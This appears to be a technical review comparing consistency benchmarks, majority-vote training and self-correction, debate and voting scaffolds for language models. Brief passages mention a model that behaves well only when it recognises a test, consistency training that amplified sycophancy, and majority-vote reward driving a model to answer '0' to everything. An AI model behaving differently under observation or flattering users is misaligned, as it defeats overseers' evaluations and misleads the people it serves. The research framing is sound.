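A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares nine models with human survey respondents. One model, Scout, repeated its answers about 93% of the time, but it contradicted itself on opposing personality items about 21% of the time (for example, by agreeing that it is talkative and also that it is quiet). Both rates were higher than the humans'.

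On another set of questions, people gave matching answers to different wordings of the same question about 85% of the time, Scout about 90%, and the other eight models 100%. Researchers want these models to stand in for people, so the best result would be to match the human rate rather than to score 100%.

Reordering the answer options affected some models much more than others. When the options for a question about attention to politics were reversed, the share of people choosing one particular answer fell by about 4.4 percentage points. The share fell by about 10.6 points for a Mistral model but changed by half a point or less for Scout and for models from OpenAI and Qwen. These figures compare totals, so they would not show individual changes that cancel out.

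### Consistency without accuracy

Three simple programs show why a consistency score needs an accuracy score beside it. Suppose they answer yes-or-no questions about statements, half of which are true:

| Program | Repeated runs | Rewordings | Negation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always the wrong answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Right 90% of the time, with random errors | 82% | 82% | 82% | 90% |

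The program that is always wrong passes all three tests, but the most accurate program scores lowest on repeated runs and rewordings. Two of its answers are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time.

Rules that combine several statements are harder to satisfy. If P is true and Q is false, a program that is always wrong would answer "no" to P but "yes" to "P and Q", contradicting itself. But a program whose answers described a coherent fictional world would still pass every logical test.

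### Humanity's First Exam

One way around this problem is to require answers that are both consistent and right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 easy questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, started from social media posts about elementary mistakes by language models and wrote new questions that each test a single skill. In one question, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them.

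The main score, family pass^4, counts a family of four question variants only if the model answers all four correctly on every repeated attempt. A more lenient score requires only one success in four tries. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try and passed every family on the lenient score, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap between the two scores was much larger for weaker models. Across a dozen models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lenient score was never below 98.5%, but family pass^4 went as low as 18.6%.

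Each family has four variants, and four attempts at each make sixteen answers. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen right for only about 61% of families. The best models did so for a much larger share, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. These models also solved every family when they had four tries, so their failures were intermittent, and voting over repeated attempts might remove some of them.

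Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts and a failure would look absurd to people. The exam therefore contains the kinds of easy question that models are most likely to get wrong, so the 85.8% doesn't apply to easy questions in general.

Humanity's First Exam also relies heavily on images. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 questions with images and 228 with text only. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%. More reasoning helped much less on image questions than on text questions, so text scaffolds may have little effect on a large part of the gap.

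Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that a rival's model came first, which is some evidence that the benchmark doesn't favour Google DeepMind's own models.

### Betting against a forecaster

Forecasts can't be scored until the outcome is known, so consistency is one of the few things a tester can check right away. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance and its opposite a 40% chance. We can treat these as the prices, 0.70 and 0.40, of two tickets that each pay 1 if their outcome occurs. A bettor who sells both tickets collects 1.10. Exactly one ticket pays, so the bettor hands over 1 and keeps 0.10 whatever happens. If the probabilities had added up to 90%, the bettor could have made the same profit by buying both tickets.

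Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this into a score. In their imaginary market, prices move as the bettor trades, so the bettor can't sell every ticket at the first price. If p is the model's probability for the event and q its probability for the opposite, the largest profit the bettor can guarantee is

V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

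Forecasts of 70% and 40% give a V of about 0.011. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the score for forecasts of 50% and 60%. The same error gives a higher score near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but their V is 0.057.

They tested ten such rules on questions from prediction markets and on questions they generated from news articles. The results date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. These are the figures for five rules. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and the correlations compare inconsistency with forecasting error across a range of models and prompts:

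| Rule | Failures, market / news | Correlation with Brier score, market / news |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Two wordings get the same probability | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| If P implies Q, then Q is at least as likely as P | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| P times "Q if P" equals "P and Q" | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| P equals the weighted average of "P if Q" and "P if not Q" | 47% / 45% | 0.20 / −0.11 |

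The rule for conditional probabilities predicted forecasting accuracy well on both sets of questions, but on the news questions, forecasters that followed the rule for opposites more closely tended to be less accurate. Choosing the best of ten rules after seeing the results makes that rule look better than it is. With all ten rules combined, the correlations with Brier scores were 0.62 and 0.49. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, the general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same scores. Much of the link between consistency and forecasting accuracy may therefore exist because better models are better at both, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge.

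A program that answers 50% to every question would satisfy the rules for opposites, rewordings and weighted averages, but it would have a Brier score of 0.25 and no forecasting skill.

### Which scaffolds improve consistency

Developers of scaffolds have mostly measured something else:

| Scaffold | What the developers mainly measured |
|---|---|
| Self-consistency voting | Accuracy |
| Weighting chains by meaning | Accuracy |
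| Latent self-consistency | Accuracy, and how often it picks the most common answer |
| Semantic Self-Verification | Accuracy, and the share of answers it can verify |
| SERC | Share of facts that a web search supports |
| Semantic entropy | Discrimination |
| ArbitrageForecaster | Consistency and forecasting accuracy |

An accuracy gain doesn't show how a scaffold affects consistency. Voting, for example, makes repeated answers to one question more stable but can make the answers to two rewordings disagree more often. Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time to one wording and 40% of the time to the other. With one sample per wording, the two answers agree 48% of the time. If each answer is instead a majority vote over five samples, the chances of "yes" become 68.3% and 31.7%, and agreement falls to 43.3%. With very many samples, the votes almost always disagree, because each almost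 always returns the more likely answer for its wording.

ArbitrageForecaster, a scaffold by Paleka and colleagues, is designed to make a model's forecasts more consistent. To answer a question, it writes a related one, such as its opposite, and has the model forecast both. It then finds the pair of consistent probabilities that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against the model's forecasts, and returns the one for the original question. For example, forecasts of 70% for an event and 40% for its opposite become 65.2% and 34.8%.

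A scaffold that combines a model's forecasts for a question and a rewording of it doesn't guarantee consistent answers when a user asks the two questions separately. Suppose the model gives 50% for a question, 60% for a rewording and 70% for a rewording of the rewording. The scaffold would return about 55% for the original, from the first two forecasts, but about 65% for the rewording, from the last two. Applying the scaffold to its own output brings the answers closer together but requires more model calls. Four rounds can take 16 forecasts when the consistency rule involves two questions.

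Paleka and colleagues ran the scaffold on GPT-4o mini for up to four rounds. It made the model more consistent on each rule it enforced, and further rounds helped more. The gain was largest for opposites. But the scaffold did not reliably improve consistency on other rules or forecasting accuracy. The experiments were small because of their cost, and the model is old, but they are direct evidence that a scaffold can raise one consistency score without making the model's other answers more coherent or more accurate.

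### The case for consistency as a training goal

Pres and colleagues think a lasting solution has to change the model itself. Ordinary training scores each answer separately. They propose adding a score for groups of related answers, so that training maximises

L + λ · E[φ]

where L is the ordinary objective, φ is the consistency score, E is its average over sampled answers, and λ determines how much consistency counts.

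Their most persuasive argument is that unless training compares two answers, it can't directly target a contradiction between them, such as a verdict that changes to suit the user's beliefs.

They also argue that consistency provides a training signal that is easy to get. Developers have already used much of the public text on the internet, and correct labels are expensive. Checking whether two answers contradict each other is often easier than producing the right answer, and a language model can do much of the checking. Some checks, such as calibration, still require someone to establish which answers are right.

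A third benefit would be better oversight. Testers can compare a model's description of its own behaviour, such as which requests it would refuse, with what it does. Training the two to agree could make models easier to audit. Pres and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a model with a more unified picture of itself might also become better at recognising tests and behaving well only during them.

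The main difficulty is that φ doesn't indicate which of two conflicting answers to change. Suppose a model answers that Janet sells 9 eggs a day at $2 each and makes $14. Training could change the income to $18 or the number of eggs to 7, and either change would get the best possible score because it makes the answers consistent. The ordinary objective L can favour the right change if it includes a labelled answer to one of the questions. Otherwise, training will tend to keep whichever answer the model already considers more probable.

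Pres and colleagues warn that a model could avoid contradictions by giving vague, overcautious answers. They cite a 2026 study in which consistency training amplified sycophancy in models built for the experiment. They also concede that no one yet knows when greater consistency makes a model more reliable and when it makes the model too rigid.

They hope that training on some kinds of consistency will carry over to others, much as training on some instructions helps a model follow new ones. ArbitrageForecaster showed no reliable carry-over. But it left the model's weights unchanged, so it is only weak evidence about what training would do.

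### Majority vote as a training reward

Experiments with majority-vote training provide a harder test of whether greater agreement leads to more correct answers. The usual name is test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, because the model can train on the very questions it has to answer. *TTVS* (2026) sets out the procedure. The model writes N solutions to a question, and software extracts the final answers a_1 to a_N. The most common one becomes the provisional label y*, and each solution earns the reward

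r_i = 1 if a_i = y*, and 0 otherwise

Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely. No one consults an answer key.

The reported gains are large. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), the original TTRL experiments raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, measured by a vote over 64 samples. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 points over the untrained model, and 21.7 points for its own variant, which replaces the simple vote count with a graded measure of agreement. The paper says it averages over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, but the seven models and five benchmarks it lists would make only 35.

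These results are surprising because a vote only returns the answer a model already gives most often. After training, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate on average than the original model's 64-sample vote, so the training did more than make the model repeat its earlier majority answers.

Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at many questions together. All questions share the model's weights, and each training step adds up the changes from every question in a batch. In a large batch, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on whether they push the weights in the same direction. The sum of 100 arrows of length one has a length of about 10 if they point in unrelated directions, but 100 if they all point the same way. Correct labels share a direction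 because they reward sound reasoning, while many mistakes are specific to one question and largely cancel.

Their measurements support this for five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For Qwen3-4B-Base, two training steps from separate halves of the questions had a cosine similarity of 0.606 when both halves had correct labels, and 0.600 when one half had majority labels instead. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined step still moved the model towards the right answer on 82% of those questions.

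Reversing up to 30% of the correct labels at random made the average step smaller but left its direction the same. Reversing the same share by a rule based on response length destroyed the direction, so the pattern of the errors mattered more than their number.

By the end of training, the model trained on correct answers still had better voting accuracy on new problems than the one trained on majority labels. Wilson and colleagues also expect majority labels to fail when mistakes are systematic, as with widespread misconceptions, or when the same questions recur so often that their errors build up.

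Other researchers have documented such failures. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, this kind of reward drives the probability of the model's most probable answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. The paper also reports that performance collapsed as training continued.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives the clearest example. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave "0" as its final answer to every question. When asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams but still answered "0". All of the samples agreed, so every one earned the full reward. Pres and colleagues warn about this kind of degenerate solution, which the majority reward alone does not penalise. To detect such a collapse, developers have to score some of the answers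 against a key during training.

Even without a total collapse, luck can determine which answer the model settles on. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single token, and counted a question as settled once one answer reached a probability of 95%. None of the 1,792 settled questions in the groups they kept training for 300 steps later changed its answer. In a simulation of a question with two close leading answers, the one that started slightly behind won 30% of the time because a few early samples happened to favour it. Training can therefore settle permanently on a wrong answer even when the correct one starts slightly ahead.

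Hwang and colleagues trained on at most 64 questions together, whereas Wilson and colleagues used 256 per step in their main experiment. In a small set, each question's own votes have more influence and the same questions recur, a condition under which Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up. Majority-vote training should therefore be safest with a large and varied set of questions, a model whose mistakes are scattered, and a limited number of steps. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly ties success to the reliability of the model's own labels, which developers can't determine from agreement alone.

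## Comparisons at equal cost and without the answer key

Voting uses a model's answers as they are, while other scaffolds try to improve them by having the model criticise its own work, debate with copies of itself or search through partial solutions. The best-known versions date from 2023, and their inventors reported large gains. But in many of those tests, the scaffold had an advantage unrelated to its design. It often used many more model calls than the method it was compared with, and in some tests the software checked the answer key to decide whether the model should try again.

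### How critique, debate and search work

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and rewrites it. The cycle repeats until the feedback calls for no more changes, up to four times. In one of the paper's examples, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The model's feedback is that the loop is slow and that the formula N(N + 1)/2 would be faster, and the next draft uses the formula.

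The benefit of refinement depended on the task. When GPT-4 wrote replies in a dialogue, the refined replies won 74.6% of comparisons with the first drafts. On GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy only rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute the weak maths results to the feedback, because ChatGPT responded to 94% of its maths answers by saying that everything looked good, which left nothing to correct. They also tested whether extra drafts alone could explain the gains, and found that people preferred the refined text to all four of ChatGPT's separate first drafts. This is good evidence for revising on tasks where readers judge the quality, but it doesn't extend to reasoning problems.

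*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory. An evaluator marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. After a fail, the model writes a short note about what went wrong and reads its last few notes before trying again. In one household simulation, the model had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug but couldn't find the lamp. It noted that the lamp was on desk 1, and its next attempt succeeded. The evaluator varies with the task: for programming, it runs tests that the model wrote itself, while for HotpotQA, it compares the model's answer with the correct one.

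In a debate, each copy of the model, usually called an agent, answers the question alone, then reads the others' answers and revises its own. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of counting the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answered 225 and the other 595, the correct total. The mistaken agent changed its answer to 560 after the first exchange and to 595 after the second. In some debates, all the agents started with wrong answers and ended with the right one, which a vote over their first answers could not have produced.

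Du and colleagues tested two rounds of debate among three ChatGPT agents. On GSM8K, a single answer was right 77% of the time, a majority vote 81% and debate 85%. They used only 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points and debate's lead over the vote could be due to chance. The lead was more convincing on arithmetic expressions, where debate scored 81.8% and the vote 69.0%.

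Tree of Thoughts searches through partial solutions. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested it mainly on the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The model proposes several options for the first step, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then rates each option "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", based on whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. The software collects three ratings for each option, keeps the best five and repeats the process for the next step.

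On 100 hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 74% with tree search, 4% with one chain of thought and 9% with a vote over 100 chains. An ordinary chain can't go back to revise a step, and about 60% of the chains had already failed after the first one. Voting is a weak baseline here because different correct equations can split the vote. Since a calculator can check any solution, a better comparison is the share of puzzles that at least one of 100 chains solved, which was 49%, still far below tree search.

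The gains were much smaller on ordinary benchmarks. A simple version that sampled five plans and then five solutions raised GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 90% on GSM8K and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA. Yao and colleagues did not compare these scores with those from a vote over the same number of samples.

### Giving every method the same budget

A debate in which three agents each answer once and revise twice produces nine responses, while a vote among the same agents needs only the first three. If the debate does better, the cause could be either the discussion or the extra computation. An equal-cost comparison separates these explanations by giving both methods the same number of tokens or model calls.

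In *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024), Wang and colleagues ran such comparisons on several scaffolds. They considered three measures of cost. The simplest is the number of calls. Another is the total number of tokens, n_I + n_O, where n_I counts the tokens the model reads and n_O those it writes. The third is the price,

c = α₁ · n_I + α₂ · n_O

where α₁ and α₂ are the provider's prices per token. The measures can disagree a lot for debate because the agents have to read each other's answers in every round. Eighteen calls in a debate therefore use many more tokens than 18 separate samples.

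For the main test, the researchers allowed each method at most 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question:

| Method | Set-up | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | 20 separate chains of thought | 20 |
| Debate | 6 agents, 3 rounds | 18 |
| Reflexion | 10 attempts with 9 reflections between them | 19 |

The evaluation used 100 questions from each of five datasets: GSM8K, the harder competition problems in MATH, university-level problems in TheoremQA, everyday knowledge questions in CommonsenseQA, and HotpotQA. The main models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results are dated. Voting beat both other methods on four datasets and matched them on HotpotQA. Reflexion came last throughout. The methods differed even more in tokens used than in calls made. With 100 questions per dataset, a gap of a few points on one dataset is weak evidence, but the methods ranked in the same order on nearly all of them.

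The first six calls of a six-agent debate are the same as a vote over six samples, so the two methods score the same up to that point. In the debate results, each call after the sixth added less to the debate's score than to the vote's.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity. They found that the entropy, or spread, of the agents' answers fell with every round. Agents that read the same wrong answer can all adopt it. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) also reports that agents often converge on similar responses despite efforts to keep them different. Such convergence weakens the final vote, which works best when errors are scattered.

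The researchers tested three more prompting methods under the same limits. Plan and Solve has the model write a plan first, Least to Most has it split the question into easier ones, and Progressive Hints feeds earlier answers back as hints. A plain vote over chains of thought was usually the best choice here too, except on HotpotQA, where combining Plan and Solve with voting scored higher. Progressive Hints did worst.

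Tree of Thoughts was the only scaffold that clearly passed the test, and only with a strong model. On the Game of 24 with GPT-4, the simpler methods levelled off early at low scores, so even a much larger budget would not have let them match tree search. With GPT-3.5, a vote over 100 chains did considerably better than tree search. Yao and colleagues also found a gain with GPT-3.5, from 3% to 19%, but they compared tree search with a single chain.

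Wang and colleagues then varied which model proposed the steps and which one rated them:

| Proposes steps | Rates steps | Puzzles solved | Cost for 100 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 76% | $159.87 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 72% | $33.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 38% | not given |

Accuracy depended more on good proposals than on good ratings. Using the cheaper model for ratings cut the cost by almost 80% and lowered accuracy by four points, whereas accuracy fell steeply when the software chose options at random instead of using ratings. Ratings could also make the search miss solutions. In a crossword test by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected partial solutions with rare words such as "agend", which it classified as a misspelling of "agenda". When the software ignored such rejections, it found the solutions to three puzzles that the normal search had missed, but it solved fewer puzzles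 overall.

### Retrying with the answer key

Even at equal cost, a method has an advantage if it can use the answer key. In several early tests of self-correction, the software compared each answer with the key, stopped if the answer was right, and told the model to try again if it was wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated such tests with and without the key. Without it, the model had no outside information and had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. They call this intrinsic self-correction.

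The researchers allowed up to two rounds of correction:

| Model and benchmark | First answer | With the key | Without the key, round 1 | Without the key, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
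| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

With the key, self-correction improved every score. Without it, no score improved and nearly all fell.

A little algebra explains the difference. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, h the share of right answers that the model spoils, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. The accuracy after correction is

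a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f

With the answer key, h is zero because the software prevents the model from revising right answers. Accuracy then cannot fall, however bad the model's criticism is. Without the key, correction raises accuracy only if f/h is greater than a/(1 − a), a threshold that rises with the accuracy of the model's first answers. GPT-4 gets 95.5% of its first answers right on GSM8K, so it would have to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

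On multiple-choice questions, the answer key can produce large gains without any reasoning. Each CommonsenseQA question has five options, so if the first choice is wrong, two random picks from the other four will include the right one half of the time. A program that guessed this way after each wrong answer would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% GPT-3.5 reached by criticising its own answers. It would raise GPT-4's score from 82.0% to 91.0%, well above the 85.5% GPT-4 reached through self-criticism.

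The wording of the prompts may account for some of the drop in accuracy in the tests without the answer key. On GSM8K, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. They tried more neutral prompts with two other models. After two rounds, GPT-4-Turbo scored between 90.0% and 91.0% on GSM8K, compared with 91.5% for its first answers. With the best of these prompts, it gave only one fewer correct answer on a sample of 200 questions. Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5%. The lack of improvement is therefore better supported than the decline, which depended on the model and the prompt.

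The models failed mostly because they couldn't tell which of their answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues measured this directly by asking GPT-4 whether its own answers were correct:

| Dataset | Right answers it accepted | Wrong answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 15.6% |
| MATH | 91.1% | 46.1% |
| TheoremQA | 94.5% | 23.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 98.7% | 6.0% |
| HotpotQA | 99.4% | 2.9% |

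GPT-4 accepted nearly every answer, so it would rarely have retried a wrong one. Weighting each vote by GPT-4's judgement of the answer did better than an unweighted vote on GSM8K and MATH but worse on the other three datasets.

Reflexion depended heavily on the answer key for the same reason. In a test by Wang and colleagues, it beat voting by a wide margin with the key, but the advantage disappeared when GPT-4 judged its own answers. They point out that a method with the key should be compared only with methods that also have it. For repeated sampling, this means measuring coverage, which counts a problem as solved if at least one sample is right and is much harder to beat than a majority vote.

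The original Reflexion results on HotpotQA need the same caution. Shinn and colleagues report that GPT-4's accuracy rose from 68% to 80% when it had the relevant articles and could retry. The model never saw the correct answer, as they write, but each "fail" came from a comparison with the key, so the model learned that its last answer was wrong. They also let the model retry without notes, and it solved none of the questions it had failed at first. The notes therefore seem to have helped, though they also passed on the information from the key.

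Huang and colleagues found another unfair advantage in a test of Self-Refine, where the task was to write text containing 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly tell the model to use all of them, but the feedback prompt told it to look for missing ones. Self-Refine raised the share of concepts included from 44.0% to 67.0% in the original test, and from 53.0% to 61.1% when Huang and colleagues repeated it. When they added an instruction to the first prompt to include every concept, the first draft alone covered 81.8%, and revising it with Self-Refine reduced this to 75.1%. Much of the original gain therefore came from telling the model to include all the concepts.

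### Debate against voting since 2025

Huang and colleagues also repeated Du and colleagues' debate experiment on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% and voting scored 88.2%. Voting with just three responses scored 82.5%, half a point below the nine-response debate. Many later tests have used newer models, and most have produced similar results.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared a vote among five agents with debates between the same number of agents. They tried nine versions of debate, which differed in length and in which agents could read each other's answers. These are average scores over seven benchmarks:

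| Method | Responses per question | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best version of debate | 15 | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting scored higher with a third as many responses. But Qwen's average depends on two mathematical benchmarks, where voting was far ahead. On each of the other five, at least one of the nine versions of debate beat voting, usually by one to three points. This isn't strong evidence for debate, because choosing the best version after the test favours it. Still, the two methods are closer outside mathematics than the averages suggest.

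Choi and colleagues explain the results with a simple model of debate. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer. Suppose all five agents start with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers will be right, so the new weights will be 6 and 4 and the probability of a right answer will still be 60%.

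A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Individual debates can drift towards the truth or away from it, but under these assumptions they don't improve on average. The crucial assumption is that agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. People who expect debate to help think agents can recognise the better argument, so the theorem alone can't settle whether debate helps. The measurements support the theorem, though, since the agents' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round.

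Debate improved a lot when the researchers stopped agents from abandoning right answers. Qwen's average score reached 82% to 84%, but this required the answer key to identify which answers to protect. Two variants that used the majority answer instead averaged 74% to 76%, which was better than ordinary debate but below the 76.9% from voting without any debate.

The broadest test so far is by Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They ran 23 open models, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, and compared a debate of three agents over three rounds with a vote over nine samples. On four benchmarks of 100 questions each, the average scores were:

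| Benchmark | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on three of the four benchmarks. It tied with voting on three and lost to it on CommonsenseQA. Debate also took 1.6 times as long as voting and used 3.4 times as many tokens, mainly because the agents kept rereading each other's answers. For the same number of tokens, voting could have used about 30 samples instead of nine.

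Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that makes debate look worse than it is. A model can only read a limited amount of text at once, and long debates sometimes exceeded this limit while the software gave no warning. Debate trailed voting by 1.8 points before they corrected the fault and was about level with it afterwards. Earlier tests may have underestimated debate if the fault went unnoticed, especially with models that write long answers.

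The agents did correct some mistakes. In a smaller set of debates between different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% before discussion to 87.2% after the first exchange, then stayed flat in later rounds. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for copies of one model. But across 80 such mixed teams, debate was still slightly less accurate than a vote over nine samples from the same models, by about one point on average. Assigning each agent a distinct personality, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, usually made the results worse.

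*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with isolated self-correction, in which each agent revises its answer without seeing the others'. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens but was never more accurate. Agents adopted the majority answer up to 85.5% of the time. The final vote also discarded right answers that at least one agent had given, which lowered accuracy by up to 32.3 percentage points.

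Some tests favour debate. *MADIAVE* (2025) covers a task in which GPT-4o has to infer product features that a listing implies but doesn't state. Two agents debating for five rounds scored 87.9%, compared with 86.7% for voting with the same ten calls and 85.7% for a single answer. The advantage depended on the set-up. Versions with three to five agents and two rounds scored between 85.2% and 86.8%, no better than voting overall. The comparison also measured compute in calls rather than tokens. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate only slightly beat voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. Software could use debate selectively if it could predict which questions would benefit, but the paper's attempt to do this found cases where debate was safe, not cases where it was useful.

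Newer tests are only slightly more favorable to debate. In 2023 and 2024, debate lost to voting when both used equal compute. In the best recent test, it roughly ties with voting when both generate the same number of responses, though it still needs several times as many tokens. But most of these tests used small open models. Ferreira and colleagues chose such models because the strongest ones already score so high on these benchmarks that they leave debate little room to improve them. These experiments don't show whether debate helps the strongest models on problems that are still hard for them.

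### Self-correction in reasoning models

Reasoning models often check and revise their work within a single chain of thought, so they might also be better at correcting finished answers. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It compared four ways to use a given number of reasoning tokens: one long chain, a vote over three chains, one round of self-criticism, and a method called Summary, in which the model writes three answers and then merges them into one.

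They argue that simple strategies reach a ceiling and that more elaborate ones can pass it. These are the scores with a total budget of 24,000 reasoning tokens, for the 2024 and 2025 problems:

| Strategy | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 66.7% / 60.0% | 60.0% / 53.3% | 40.0% / 33.3% |
| Vote over three | 63.3% / 60.0% | 66.7% / 53.3% | 36.7% / 46.7% |
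| One round of self-criticism | 60.0% / 66.7% | 70.0% / 46.7% | 30.0% / 33.3% |
| Summary | 80.0% / 73.3% | 70.0% / 53.3% | 40.0% / 33.3% |

Summary did best with Qwen3-8B on both years' problems. This makes sense in principle, because a model that reads three solutions can compare their working, while a vote only counts the final answers. With the DeepSeek model, Summary was no better than one long chain, and voting did better on the 2025 problems.

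Judging by the scores, the test seems to have used only 30 problems for 2024 and 15 for 2025, so Summary's lead over one chain with Qwen3-8B amounts to four problems in one year and two in the other. Chance alone can produce differences of this size. The same model's single-chain score on the 2024 problems was 63.3% with 6,000 tokens, 53.3% with 10,000 and 73.3% with 20,000. Voting may also have scored lower because the software had to find each answer in the text before counting it, and Iacobacci and colleagues suspect that it missed some. The ceiling is therefore a plausible hypothesis with some support from one model.

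Self-criticism did not clearly help or hurt in this test. It beat one long chain in two of the six comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. This result is milder than the losses Huang and colleagues found in older models.

A simpler form of self-checking looked more promising. Qwen3-8B judged whether its answer was correct and, if it judged the answer wrong, started again without seeing it. With 4,000 reasoning tokens per attempt, this raised its score on the 2024 problems from 46.7% to 66.7%. A single chain of 8,000 tokens, about as many as two attempts, scored 56.7%. When the model also wrote feedback and revised its answer instead of starting over, it scored 40.0%. The differences are again a few problems, but they suggest that a reasoning model may detect some of its mistakes without the answer key, and that a fresh attempt may be more useful than a revision.

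### Critique with information from outside

Self-correction has a much better record when the scaffold obtains information that the model didn't have when it wrote its answer, such as the output of a program or the results of a web search. Unlike an answer key, this information can be available to a user who doesn't already know the answer.

Programming provides the clearest test. Shinn and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust and removed one part of Reflexion at a time:

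| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| Written reflection, no test runs | 52% |
| Test runs, no written reflection | 60% |
| Both | 68% |

Without test runs, the model couldn't tell whether its program already worked, and it broke some correct programs by editing them. Test results alone did not help either, apparently because the model failed to use the error messages to fix its programs. The combination did best. Each problem is worth two points, so the differences amount to only four problems, but the pattern agrees with the experiments on intrinsic self-correction. On HumanEval, the full method raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%.

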